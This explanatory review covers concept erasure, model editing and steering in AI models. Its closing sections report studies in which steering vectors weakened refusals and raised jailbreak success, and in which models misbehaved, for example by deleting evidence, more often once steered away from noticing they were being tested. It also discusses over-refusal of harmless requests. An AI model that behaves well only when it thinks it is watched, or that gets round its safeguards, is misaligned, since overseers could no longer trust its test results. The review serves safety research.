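INLP can remove far more than the concept. Suppose the analyst wants to erase z in the two-variable example. The best classifier has weights (1, −1.01), and projecting out that direction leaves only the combination 1.01·x₁ + x₂, which still contains z. A second classifier would predict z correctly 75% of the time. The second projection then removes everything left, including x₂, which has nothing to do with z.

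INLP's problem is that it removes the filter and not the pattern, which here is the difference between the group averages. Mean projection removes that difference. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single mean projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP. Mean projection also changed the similarities between other words less, although INLP scored better on one test of bias.

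*LEACE* (2023) uses both directions. If a is the pattern, w is the filter and the activations average zero, its formula for a concept with two values amounts to

x′ = x − a·(w·x)/(w·a)

The filter estimates how much of the signal is present, and the method subtracts that much along the pattern. Afterwards the two groups have the same average activation, which is exactly the condition under which no linear classifier can beat a constant guess. LEACE changes the activations the least of all linear methods that achieve this. An "oracle" version changes them even less, but requires the concept's value for every example it edits. In the two-variable example, the methods give the following results.

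| Method | x₁ becomes | x₂ becomes | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, two rounds | 0 | 0 | 2.30 |
| Mean projection | 0 | x₂ | 1.80 |
| LEACE | 1.01·x₂ | x₂ | 1.29 |
| Oracle LEACE | n₁ (the noise) | x₂ | 1.00 |

All four methods remove z completely, and all but INLP leave x₂ unchanged. Some linear methods can therefore erase a concept without changing a property that is only indirectly correlated with it.

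Properties that correlate with the concept itself are harder to preserve. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a gender probe can rely on profession even when the activations contain features that predict gender perfectly. The proof covers classifiers that maximize the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest examples. If profession helps separate those examples, giving it some weight increases that distance.

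Suppose each activation has one coordinate p for profession and another g for gender, and the gender probe has weights (0.5, 1). Projecting out the probe's direction to erase gender replaces p with 0.8·p − 0.4·g. A hiring classifier ignores g and accepts anyone with a positive p. Two applicants both have p = 0.3, but one has g = 1 and the other has g = −1. Before the erasure, the classifier accepts both. Afterwards, their p values are −0.16 and 0.64, so it rejects the first and accepts the second because of their gender.

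In experiments on four datasets, Kumar and colleagues found that INLP removed more of the useful features as the concept's correlation with the task rose, until the classifier did no better than chance. As the hiring example shows, accuracy can drop because erasing a concept also removes useful features correlated with it. The drop is therefore not reliable evidence that the model was using the concept, although researchers sometimes treat it as such.

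### When a correlate gives the concept away

Even if the analyst finds and erases exactly the right direction, a correlate can still reveal the concept. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a two-dimensional model. One axis encodes whether a verb is singular or plural, and the other encodes which verb it is. In the model's text, 70% of the verbs are "goes" and 30% are "walk", so "go" and "walks" never occur.

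Erasing the number axis is the correct intervention, but the verb axis still gives the number away, since "go" is always singular in this text and "walk" is always plural. The information left is

−0.7·log₂ 0.7 − 0.3·log₂ 0.3 = 0.88 bits

The remaining 0.88 bits are all the information there was about number. Reducing this to zero requires erasing the verb axis too, which leaves nothing. The measure can't be used to identify the right axis either, because erasing the verb axis instead would also leave 0.88 bits.

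Guerner and colleagues therefore measure the remaining information under a different distribution. They split each activation into the part they plan to erase and the part they plan to keep, then pair the two parts at random. Representations of "go" and "walk" now both come with a singular number 70% of the time and a plural one 30% of the time, so the verb no longer predicts the number.

| Axis erased | Information left in ordinary text | Information left with random pairing |
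|---|---|---|
| Number (correct) | 0.88 bits | 0 |
| Verb (wrong) | 0.88 bits | 0.88 bits |

By this criterion, an eraser succeeds if the kept part has no influence of its own on the concept, even if it still predicts the concept in real text. The researchers also require the erased part to contain all the information about the concept and nothing else, and the kept part to preserve everything else about the next word.

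They tested LEACE in this way on verb number in GPT-2 and Llama 2. It removed 78% of the information about number in GPT-2 and 76% in Llama 2, and the models kept essentially all the other information about the next word. It removed an average of 64% across all the concepts tested, which included the gender of French adjectives and opinions in restaurant reviews. For the restaurant concepts, the ordinary measure usually gave a much lower figure, as one would expect if LEACE had found roughly the right direction but correlates still revealed the opinion. The rest of the shortfall could come from correlates that distorted the direction or from concepts that the models do not store linearly, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two.

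Random pairing also creates activations that the model would never produce from real text, and the criterion is reliable only to the extent that the model behaves sensibly on them.

The criterion is too lenient for protecting privacy, because any correlate that predicts the concept leaks it, whatever the correlate's causal role. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies hospitals that share representations of chest X-rays instead of the images. The recipients are allowed to diagnose pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, but should not learn whether a patient has a chest tube. Chest tubes are used to treat collapsed lungs, so having one correlates directly with the diagnosis.

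There are two ways to define success. Overall erasure requires patients with and without a tube to have the same average representation. Erasure within the task requires this separately among patients with a pneumothorax and among those without one. He and colleagues prove that no method can satisfy both if the tube and the diagnosis are associated and the representation still carries a linear signal for the diagnosis. The core of the argument is short. If the tube makes no difference within either diagnosis, the overall difference between patients with and without a tube is

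(difference in their rates of pneumothorax) × (difference in average representation between the two diagnoses)

The product is zero only if one of the factors is.

For example, suppose 60% of patients with a tube have a pneumothorax, compared with 10% of the others. A score that makes the overall averages equal might look like this:

| | Pneumothorax | No pneumothorax | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
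| Tube | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.1 |
| No tube | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |

An audit that compares only the overall averages would find nothing, but among patients with the same diagnosis, those with a tube score half a point lower. The score has also become worse at diagnosis, because the gap between patients who have both the disease and a tube and patients who have neither has shrunk from 1 to 0.5.

He and colleagues found this pattern in practice. After LEACE, an attacker who saw only the X-ray representations did worse at detecting tubes than someone who guessed from the diagnosis alone, but tubes were still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. Across 85 pairs of attributes in celebrity photographs, the two kinds of audit disagreed more when the attributes were more strongly associated.

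Their alternative, TC-LEACE, equalizes the averages within each diagnosis. It recovered most of the diagnostic performance lost with LEACE, with about the same leakage within diagnoses. It does not remove the information that the diagnosis itself carries about the tube. With the invented rates above, someone who knew only the diagnosis would rank a random patient with a tube above a random patient without one 75% of the time, counting ties as half. No eraser can prevent this while leaving the diagnosis predictable.

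### Protecting a chosen correlate

An analyst who knows which correlate matters can build it into the method. Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, look for a projection P that meets two conditions:

P·a = 0
P·b = b

Here a is the covariance of the activations with the concept, and b is their covariance with the correlate. For example, if a = (1, 0) and b = (1, 1), the projection turns (x₁, x₂) into (x₂, x₂), which removes any shift along a and leaves shifts along b unchanged. No such projection exists if a and b point the same way. In higher dimensions, many projections meet both conditions, and the method, SPLICE, picks the one that changes the activations least.

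The researchers tested it on sentences about people's occupations. They wanted to erase gender stereotypes, such as the suggestion that a plumber is a man, while keeping gender that is part of a word's definition, as in "waitress". The table shows the factor by which a one-unit increase in each score multiplied the odds of "he" over "she", so a value of 1 means no influence. SAL is a more general form of mean projection.

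| Method | Stereotype, Llama 2 7B | Definition, Llama 2 7B | Stereotype, Llama 3 8B | Definition, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.59 | 15.71 | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| SAL | 0.80 | 5.90 | 0.87 | 3.50 |
| LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 | 0.88 | 7.68 |
| SPLICE | 0.79 | 24.27 | 0.82 | 13.43 |

All three methods removed the stereotype's influence, and SPLICE kept more of the definition's influence than the other two. But preserving a covariance did not preserve behaviour, since Llama 2 relied on the definition more than before and Llama 3 relied on it less.

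SPLICE helps only in some settings. Holsteg and colleagues prove that a new linear classifier trained on the erased activations, with no penalty on large weights, makes the same predictions whether the erasure used SAL, LEACE or SPLICE. The three methods remove the same direction and differ only in how they arrange what is left, which a new classifier can undo. The arrangement matters when the later layers are frozen, as they usually are in a language model. SPLICE sometimes fails in middle layers, where forcing it to keep the correlate can distort the activations. The theorem of He and colleagues also applies to SPLICE, so whenever the concept and the task label are associated, the concept stays detectable among examples with the same label.

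Often nobody knows which correlates need protection. In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) try to limit the damage by keeping the edited activations close to ones that occur naturally. They train a non-linear probe for the concept and find the change that would most reduce its prediction. They then keep only the part of that change that lies along directions in which similar, unedited activations vary. Each step covers a fraction of the distance to neighbouring activations, and they retrain the probe every eight rounds. They evaluated the method in 119 settings across text and images. Applying it after earlier erasers consistently reduced how much of the concept a probe could still recover, with little harm to the other concepts they checked.

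Keeping edited activations close to natural ones avoids putting the model in states it has never been in, but it doesn't separate properties that always occur together. In the two-verb example, the only natural activations are those for "goes" and "walk", so an edit restricted to them changes the verb along with the number.

Simai and Ravfogel (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, also work without task labels. They train an autoencoder meant to remove only the concept, and report a better balance between erasure and usefulness than competing methods that use task labels. Their goal is a representation statistically independent of the concept, which in the two-verb example would still require removing the verb.

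### Image generators

Text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion can reproduce copyrighted characters, private individuals and explicit material, and developers use concept erasure to suppress them. The same dilemma arises here, because erasing a concept can damage similar ones, and the concept can still come back when a prompt describes its usual surroundings.

*Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) introduces EraseBench, a benchmark for measuring the first kind. One test erases "cat" and then prompts the model for tigers and cheetahs. Another erases one half of a familiar pair, such as the sun in "sun and moon", and prompts the model for the other half. An image classifier checks whether each picture matches its prompt. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. The first three columns of figures come from ten erased concepts with visually similar neighbours,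 and the last comes from ten familiar pairs.

| Method | Erased concept (lower is better) | Its synonyms (lower is better) | Similar concepts (higher is better) | Other half of a pair (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 86.5 | 90.2 | 85.0 | 88.5 |
| ESD | 24.5 | 50.5 | 65.9 | 70.6 |
| UCE | 41.8 | 68.3 | 82.7 | 86.1 |
| Receler | 8.1 | 20.0 | 65.4 | 57.5 |
| MACE | 15.6 | 37.7 | 66.4 | 70.7 |
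| AdvUnlearn | 8.7 | 39.1 | 64.3 | 64.6 |

UCE barely harmed similar concepts, but the edited model still generated the erased concept 42% of the time. The other four methods erased more thoroughly but lost about 20 points on similar concepts. Erasing artists' styles did more damage. When Receler erased one painter's style, accuracy for similar painters fell from 69% to 23%.

Damage to the other concept in a pair was about as large as damage to lookalikes, and larger with Receler. This is only weak evidence that co-occurrence in the training data binds concepts together, because some pairs also look alike (the sun and the moon are both bright discs in the sky) and the benchmark doesn't measure how often the concepts occur together in that data.

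Can a better method avoid both failures? Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, argue that it can't when concepts overlap inside the model. They define a concept's region as the set of activations from prompts that produce it, and prove that

γ ≥ κ·(1 − ε)/L

where κ is the share of the erased concept's region that other concepts also occupy, and ε is the highest chance that any prompt still produces the erased concept. L limits how fast the chance of drawing a concept can change as the activations move, and γ is how far the activations for other concepts move on average. If a prompt used to produce a horse every time and may now do so with probability at most ε, its activations have to move by at least (1 − ε)/L. Where horses and donkeys share a region, the activations for donkeys move as well.

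The theorem shows that a concept cannot be perfectly erased without disturbing overlapping concepts. It is less informative about how much harm to expect, because the bound is small when L is large and because activations can change without degrading the image.

Wang and colleagues tested 13 erasure methods, including some designed to protect other concepts, and none achieved both strong erasure and strong preservation. Averaged over five erased concepts, indirect prompts such as "a jockey at the racetrack" recovered the concept only 3.5% of the time after erasure with STEREO, but STEREO scored 18 out of 100 for preserving neighbouring concepts. SEOT scored 85 for preservation, but indirect prompts recovered the concept 24.5% of the time.

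The researchers estimated overlap by counting how many of a concept's activations lay close to those of a neighbour. The overlap was 0.89 for "dog" and 0.27 for "castle", even though castles have plenty of neighbours, such as fortresses and palaces. STEREO's preservation score fell steadily as overlap rose, from 32 for "castle" to 2 for "dog". Because 32 is still a poor score for a concept with so little overlap, much of STEREO's damage probably comes from the method itself.

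The overlap can arise outside the text encoder, which turns a prompt into numbers. In SDXL, nine of ten concepts overlapped in the encoder. In FLUX, none of the five tested did, yet erasure still damaged neighbouring concepts more than others. Wang and colleagues treat this comparison as descriptive. Neither the comparison nor the theorem shows that concepts overlap because they occur together in the training images.

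Within these limits, some trade-offs are better than others. Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, developed a method called CARE that erases along

d = (C + γ·I)⁻¹·t

Here t is the raw direction for the target, C measures how strongly a small bank of protected concepts occupies each direction, and γ is now a setting the developer chooses. Suppose t = (1, 1), where the first coordinate is specific to Snoopy and the second is common to cartoons. If the protected cartoons have a C of 0 along the first coordinate and 4.5 along the second, and γ is 0.5, then d is (2, 0.2). The erased direction contains a tenth as much "cartoon" as "Snoopy". A very large γ would restore the original proportions.

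With γ at 0.5, CARE erased Snoopy slightly more thoroughly than AdaVD, the method it builds on, and made smaller changes to pictures of Mickey Mouse, SpongeBob, Pikachu, dogs and legislators. When the researchers erased Snoopy and Mickey together, CARE again changed the other characters less, but it removed Mickey less thoroughly than AdaVD did. His match with the prompt fell from 26.6 to 22.6, compared with 19.9 under AdaVD. These scores don't measure whether an erased character can be recovered through context.

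A model may retain a concept that no longer appears in the images it generates. In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) restored some erased concepts by intervening on the model's activations.

### Editing a fact

Model editing changes a fact in a language model's weights, for example so that Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami instead of Paris Saint-Germain. Many editors treat a middle layer as a lookup table in which the weights W turn a key k, produced by the subject's name, into a value v that leads to the answer. If the new value differs from the old one by r, the smallest change to the weights that produces it is

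ΔW = r·kᵀ/|k|²

The edit also changes the value of any other fact with key k′ by r·(k·k′)/|k|². If the two keys have equal length and a cosine of 0.6, the other fact's value changes by 0.6r. Some editing methods refine this formula. AlphaEdit, for example, allows only changes that preserve the values for a stored set of keys.

Editing one fact should also change some others. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) uses six tests to separate wanted from unwanted consequences. The table applies them to an edit that gives the musician Prince an additional sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

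| Test | Example | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Carminowe's siblings | Now include Prince |
| Composition with the new object | Professions of Prince's siblings | Now include Carminowe's |
| Composition with another subject | Siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records | Now include Carminowe |
| Alias | Siblings of Prince Roger Nelson | Now include Carminowe |
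| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is Prince's sibling | Stays true |
| Other relations | Prince's mother | Stays the same |

The RippleEdits benchmark contains about 5,000 edits. The three editing methods tested on it usually changed the target fact but often failed to update other facts that follow from it. Stating the new fact in the prompt, without changing the weights, gave the best results.

An edit's wanted and unwanted ripple effects are hard to separate because they pass through the same weights. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, applied five editors to the language model GPT-J. On average, the edits changed 63% of the related facts that should have changed. They also changed 65% of the facts that the model had known and should have kept. Unwanted changes were more common when the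 keys of the kept facts were close to the edited fact's key or to one another. The researchers call these patterns correlational because they did not vary the closeness themselves.

Closeness between the facts that should change can also cause trouble. For any two keys, the edited weights have to satisfy

(W + ΔW)·(k₁ − k₂) = v₁ − v₂

If the keys are only 0.1 apart and the intended values are 2 apart, the weights must magnify that difference twentyfold, which is likely to disturb other facts. The researchers' method, joint neighbourhood optimization, therefore chooses the new values together. It penalizes large differences in value between facts with similar keys, and large changes to any fact whose key is close to that of a fact that should stay the same. If the planned values wouldn't produce the right answers, it skips the edit. The method improved the measures of both wanted changes and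 preservation on RippleEdits by at least 7%.

### Representation shattering

A single edit can also disrupt the geometry that a model uses to relate many facts. Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, studied this in an artificial world of 2,048 entities arranged in three circular orders. In each order, an entity has eight relations, one for each neighbour up to four steps away in either direction. They trained a small transformer on random walks through these relations, and its internal representations formed rings that matched these orders.

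They then used a standard editor to change one fact, such as which entity follows entity 1. The edit distorted the representations of many other entities and sometimes destroyed the ring. The model became worse at recalling facts it had seen and at inferring ones it had not. The damage grew with the distance around the circle between the old answer and the new one. Editing facts about the days of the week produced similar damage in the pretrained language models Llama and Mamba.

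The damage in this world comes from logical connections between the relations, not from an accidental correlation. One ring encodes all eight relations, so moving a single neighbour contradicts the other seven. An edit that puts Thursday immediately after Monday is inconsistent unless the rest of the week moves too, and moving a day further creates a larger contradiction. Correcting an error in an otherwise consistent structure may do less harm than inserting a falsehood, so experiments that insert invented facts could overstate the damage from ordinary corrections.

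### Predicting which facts will change

In *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*, Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) try to predict an edit's unwanted ripple effects before making it. They collected 11,427 facts about 6,140 subjects. Their method, CLaRE, runs each fact through the model up to the last of the middle layers thought to store facts, and records the activation at the end of the subject's name. The cosine similarity between two facts' activations is their entanglement score.

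The researchers tested the score on 1,000 pairs of facts for each of three language models, editing one fact in each pair and measuring the effect on the other. They recorded how much the model's scores for all possible next tokens and the log-probability of the original answer changed. The table gives the range of rank correlations across five editing methods. GradSim is an earlier method that compares gradients instead of activations.

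| Model | CLaRE, all next-token scores | CLaRE, original answer | GradSim, both measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.85–0.92 | 0.75–0.82 | 0.53–0.56 |
| GPT-J | 0.86–0.92 | 0.80–0.85 | 0.51–0.69 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.80–0.88 | 0.70–0.80 | 0.31–0.47 |

These correlations are much higher than those between the cosine of two steering directions and the side effects of steering. This may be because, under the editing formula, an edit affects another fact in proportion to how similar the two facts' keys are, and CLaRE measures something close to that similarity near the layers that the editor changes. CLaRE also predicts only the size of a ripple effect, while predicting the side effects of steering requires getting their direction right.

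The choice of pairs probably also raises the correlations. Baser and colleagues selected pairs to cover a wide range of ripple sizes. Ripple sizes may vary much less among randomly drawn pairs, which would make the ripples harder to rank.

CLaRE shows that overlap between facts inside a model predicts damage, but it doesn't show where the overlap comes from. In the paper's example, editing a political fact changes an answer about music, although the two are unrelated in meaning. Such facts might overlap because they occur in similar texts, because the model has too few dimensions to keep them apart, or because the sentences have the same form. Baser and colleagues did not measure how often the facts occur together in the training text.

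### What to protect and what to test

Before erasing a concept or editing a fact, the analyst has to decide which correlates may still reveal it. If the aim is to stop a model from acting on gender, it may be acceptable for profession to keep predicting gender. Hiding gender from an outsider means removing that correlation too, and the analyst has to accept losing some information about profession.

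The list of things to protect can include facts that logically should not change with the edit, such as who Prince's mother is. It can also include the facts whose activations in the model are most similar to those of the edit's target, even if they look unrelated, and anything whose loss would harm the intended use, whatever its similarity score. Facts that should change with the edit belong on a separate list, because protecting them would block the wanted changes.

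An editing method that protects a list of facts will tend to do well on that list, so some of the closest neighbours should be left off it and used only for testing. Testing a random sample of distant facts or concepts can also reveal damage that the similarity score missed.

The tests themselves depend on the intervention:

- After erasing a concept from activations, train new probes for it, both linear and non-linear, on the whole dataset and within each value of the task label. Also check whether the final decisions have started to depend on the concept, as in the hiring example.
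- After erasing a concept from an image generator, try prompts that name it, prompts that use synonyms and prompts that only describe its usual surroundings. Then ask for its closest neighbours and for things that often appear with it.
- After editing a fact, ask about aliases, logical consequences and other facts about the same subject, as well as the held-out neighbours. If the editor can decline edits, report how often it does, since refusing the hardest cases also lowers the damage rate.

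As with steering, methods can be compared fairly only when they succeed equally well on the target. Comparisons of fact-editing methods should also include putting the correction in the prompt.

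## Safety interventions that move more than their target

Steering language models to reduce hallucination, social bias or needless refusals also changed other safety behaviours in most published tests. Refusal of harmful requests is easy to weaken by accident, and ordinary tests can miss this because it appears mainly when someone tries to get around the refusal.

### An early test on social bias

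Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested 29 sparse autoencoder (SAE) features related to social bias and politics in Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers steered the model with each feature at several strengths, then measured 11 kinds of bias and its general knowledge. The model kept its general knowledge at steering factors between −5 and 5, so they looked for side effects within that range.

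In an Anthropic study, moving a feature that responds to discussions of gender bias from −5 to 5 increased the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%. Steering a feature for opposition to abortion increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, compared with 3.9% for a feature about immigration. Anthropic suggests that the concepts may be correlated. This is plausible because the two positions often appear together in political writing, but the study did not examine the training text.

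The measurements were rough, based on multiple-choice questions with ten sampled answers each. In a small comparison, written prompts were about as effective and selective as steering.

### A benchmark for safety side effects

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader test in *SteeringSafety*. They used five methods to steer Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, with three aims: removing refusal, reducing hallucination and reducing social bias. They then evaluated the steered models on 18 datasets, which cover these three targets as well as reasoning, honesty, moral and political judgement, and social behaviours such as sycophancy (uncritical agreement with the user).

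The researchers steered models only away from refusal. Steering towards refusal tends to make a model refuse everything, and the unsteered models already complied with fewer than 5% of the harmful requests, which left little room for improvement. The refusal results therefore apply to attacks on a model's safeguards, not to attempts to strengthen them.

For the target, the score is the share of the remaining gap that steering closes:

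effectiveness = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

For everything else, it is the root mean square change:

entanglement = √( average of (score after − score before)² )

A change of 30 points on one of 16 datasets and none on the others gives an entanglement of 7.5 points, so entanglement can be small even when the change on one dataset is large.

Removing refusal worked best. The two strongest methods closed more than half of the gap in every model except Gemma-2-2B. Bias steering closed less than 20%, and hallucination results varied widely between models.

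For every target, the largest side effects were on social behaviours and on moral and political judgement. These effects exceeded 10 points in Llama and reached about 5 in the other two models, while reasoning scores changed by less than 2. Removing refusal made models more sycophantic and more inclined to prolong conversations. It also made Llama much worse on toxic statements and everyday moral questions, but barely affected Qwen on either.

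Some side effects reversed between models. Steering against hallucination (answers that contradict the supplied text) moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. Siu and colleagues used the same contrast set for both models, so if political views had simply correlated with hallucination in that data, both should probably have moved the same way. The researchers hypothesize that superposition is the cause, but they did not measure whether any of these behaviours correlate in the training text, directly or indirectly.

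By default, the researchers discarded any steering setting that changed the model's next-word predictions on ordinary instructions too much. Without this filter, steering on refusal and hallucination became more effective, but the side effects often more than doubled. They also tried conditional steering, which intervenes only when a prompt resembles those it is meant for. On refusal, this was as effective as steering without the filter, and its side effects were close to those with the filter. It worked poorly for bias because the bias questions were too similar to the ordinary instructions used for calibration. Even with conditional steering, reducing hallucination left Llama partly willing to answer harmful requests, more biased and worse at moral judgement.

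The paper also compares methods by dividing effectiveness by entanglement, but this ratio can be misleading. Raising a bias score from 90% to 91% counts as 10% effectiveness because it closes a tenth of the gap to 100%. If the average side effect is also one point, the ratio is 10, even though the target moved no more than the other scores did on average. This may help explain why one method had ratios above 7 for bias in two models despite its small effect on the target.

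### Harmless steering that weakens refusal

A developer may steer a model for reasons unrelated to safety. Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, computed two steering vectors for each of Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B. One was meant to reduce refusals of harmless requests, and the other to make the model answer in JSON, a data format that programs can read.

The compliance vector's effect on safety is unsurprising because refusal is part of its target. To make the vector, the researchers paired 100 harmless instructions with the start of a refusal and the start of a helpful answer, found the refusal vector that separates the two, and reversed its sign. In Llama-3-8B, the compliance vector lowered refusals of harmless requests from 2% to 0% and raised harmful answers to harmful requests from 2% to 38.5%.

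JSON formatting is a better test of an unrelated property. The two groups contained the same queries, with and without an instruction to use JSON, so they could not differ in subject. Steering raised the share of valid JSON answers by 6 to 13 percentage points. In Llama-2-7B, it also raised harmful answers from 0% to 11.5%. Jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's refusals, also succeeded more often. One automated method succeeded on 89% of harmful requests with JSON steering and 77% without it. Two other methods gained 4 and 6 points, but on only 50 requests, so the gains are two and three extra successes.

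Xiong and colleagues suggest that steering a model toward JSON weakens refusal by changing the first words of its response. Refusals usually begin with an apology in ordinary prose. A model that starts its response in JSON is less likely to write that apology, and the rest of the response has to follow from the opening. Steering changed next-word probabilities most in the first few words, which is consistent with this explanation. If it is right, the format itself weakens refusal, and JSON and harm need not be correlated in any dataset. Prompting an unsteered model for JSON would show how much of the loss of refusal comes from the format alone.

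Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, tested steering vectors for traits and opinions in six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They gave the steered models 100 harmful requests, with and without simple jailbreaks. Steering usually changed the rate of harmful answers by less than 15 percentage points without a jailbreak, but with one the change ranged from a fall of 50 points to a rise of 57.

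Steering towards sycophancy generally increased harmful answers, while steering towards opposition to LGBTQ rights reduced them. But the second vector also sharply increased refusals of harmless requests in the Qwen models, so it did not make the models better at recognizing harm. Its effect would have looked like an improvement on a safety test that included only harmful requests.

### Reducing over-refusal

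Over-refusal means rejecting harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about making a realistic prop knife for a play. Reducing it without weakening justified refusals is a demanding test of selectivity. Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff*, divide the question into three parts:

- General specificity means that fluency and unrelated abilities stay the same.
- Control specificity means that a related behaviour stays the same, in this case refusal of plainly harmful requests.
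- Robust specificity means that the related behaviour also survives a change in conditions, in this case a jailbreak.

They tested five steering methods on four models with up to 8 billion parameters. The method with the most explicit protection for justified refusals, called PartialOR, works as follows:

1. Subtract the average activation on ordinary harmless requests from the average on harmless requests that sound harmful. This gives a false-refusal vector.
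2. Subtract the same harmless average from the average on harmful requests to get a true-refusal vector.
3. Remove the part of the false-refusal vector that lies along the true-refusal vector.
4. Project the remaining direction out of the model's activations.

The table shows percentages before and after this intervention. The safety score is higher when the model gives fewer harmful answers.

| Model | Harmless requests answered | Safety, plain harmful requests | Safety, with jailbreaks |
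|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84 → 93 | 97 → 94 | 55 → 30 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 84 → 91 | 88 → 93 | 60 → 48 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68 → 96 | 95 → 96 | 92 → 83 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 63 → 72 | 92 → 96 | 60 → 50 |

PartialOR appears successful on the first two measures, and general knowledge, mathematics and fluency changed little. But safety under jailbreaks fell in all four models, with PartialOR and with every other method tested. The falls ranged from 5 to 30 points. The paper's text gives larger figures, such as 35% to 55% for Llama-3.1-8B, because they are relative to the starting score.

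Goyal and Daumé chose the steering strength by balancing answers to harmless requests against answers to plain harmful ones, so their choice could not protect against a weakness that plain requests don't reveal. In a two-dimensional plot of the activations, harmful requests with a jailbreak lay much closer to harmless requests than plain harmful ones did. A vector that makes the model more willing to answer harmless requests could therefore also make it more willing to answer harmful ones with a jailbreak.

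### How far overlap with refusal explains the damage

Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that a single direction largely controls refusal in several language models. Adding it to a model's activations causes refusals, and removing it prevents them. A steering vector meant for another property could therefore weaken refusal if it points partly in the opposite direction.

Li and colleagues tested this idea by measuring the cosine between each steering vector and the refusal direction, which they computed as the difference between the model's mean activations on harmful and harmless requests. In five of the six models, under one type of jailbreak, the cosine explained 85% to 91% of the variation in how much the vectors changed the rate of harmful answers. The smallest model showed no relationship. In the largest, each 0.1 increase in cosine corresponded to an effect about 19 points lower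 per unit of steering strength. The reported statistics imply only about nine vectors per model, so these percentages are less precise than they look.

The researchers then removed the component along the refusal direction from each vector before steering. This shrank the change in harmful answers by only 11% to 25% on average, depending on the model. The change should have almost disappeared if that component caused all the damage. Chance could explain some of the remaining change where the original changes were small, but not all of it. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, under the same jailbreak, the average change fell only from 20.6 to 17.4 points.

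Overlap with the refusal direction is a good warning sign, but a vector with low overlap can still be unsafe. Li and colleagues suggest this may be because refusal depends on several directions, or because later layers turn the edited vector back into something that affects refusal.

The refusal direction in these studies is a pattern rather than a filter, so the model may use other directions to decide whether to refuse.

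In the two-variable example, let z be +1 for harmful requests and −1 for harmless ones. Suppose the model refuses when x₁ − 1.01·x₂ is positive. The difference of means points along x₁, so a vector along x₂ has zero overlap with it. The effects on refusal of harmful requests are nevertheless large:

| Intervention | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| Project out x₂ | 87% |
| Add one unit to x₂ | 49% |

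The correlation here is indirect in the strict sense. PartialOR's protection has the same gap, because it makes the steering direction perpendicular to a difference of means. None of these studies shows that a suppressor variable caused the loss of refusal in a real model. To test for one, an analyst could measure how much a small push along the steering vector changes the probability of refusal, on plain requests and on jailbreaks, instead of relying on the angle between two average differences.

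### Steering against evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. If a model behaves well only when it recognizes a test, the test is a poor guide to how it will behave in deployment. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 showed significantly more awareness of testing in its written output than earlier models did.

Researchers steer a model away from awareness that it is being tested and check whether its behavior changes. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that steering this awareness can change how readily a model complies with harmful requests, and that the effect differs between models.

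Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, a report on its tests of that model, describes an experiment with 100 scenarios written to tempt the model into misbehavior such as deleting evidence. Without steering, the model said that the situation looked like a test in more than 80% of the scenarios and misbehaved in none.

The researchers then steered against 14 vectors, one at a time. Ten were SAE features, such as one for fake or suspicious content. The other four each came from a single pair of prompts, such as one introducing a fictional scenario and one introducing a real one. All 14 reduced remarks about testing. Misbehaviour rose to 8–9% with the most effective vectors but was between 0% and 5% with most. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the same scenarios without steering.

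As a control, the researchers steered against ten random SAE features. This reduced remarks about testing by less and caused no misbehaviour, which is good evidence that steering equally hard in an arbitrary direction would not have had the same effects. The evidence is weaker for the four prompt-pair vectors, whose lengths the researchers did not match to those of the random features.

The control does not show that the change in awareness caused the rise in misbehaviour. If a vector lowers both awareness and caution, misbehaviour could rise because the model is less cautious, even if its belief about being tested makes no difference. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't rule this out, but considers it less likely because none of the prompt pairs mentions good or bad behaviour.

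However, a pair of prompts can differ in ways nobody intended. One of the four pairs compares a sentence about testing with no sentence at all, so its vector also includes the effect of having an opening instruction. The feature for fake or suspicious content responds to false statements and promotes words such as "fraud". Steering against it may make the model more trusting in general, which could lead it to follow harmful instructions whether or not it thinks it is being tested.

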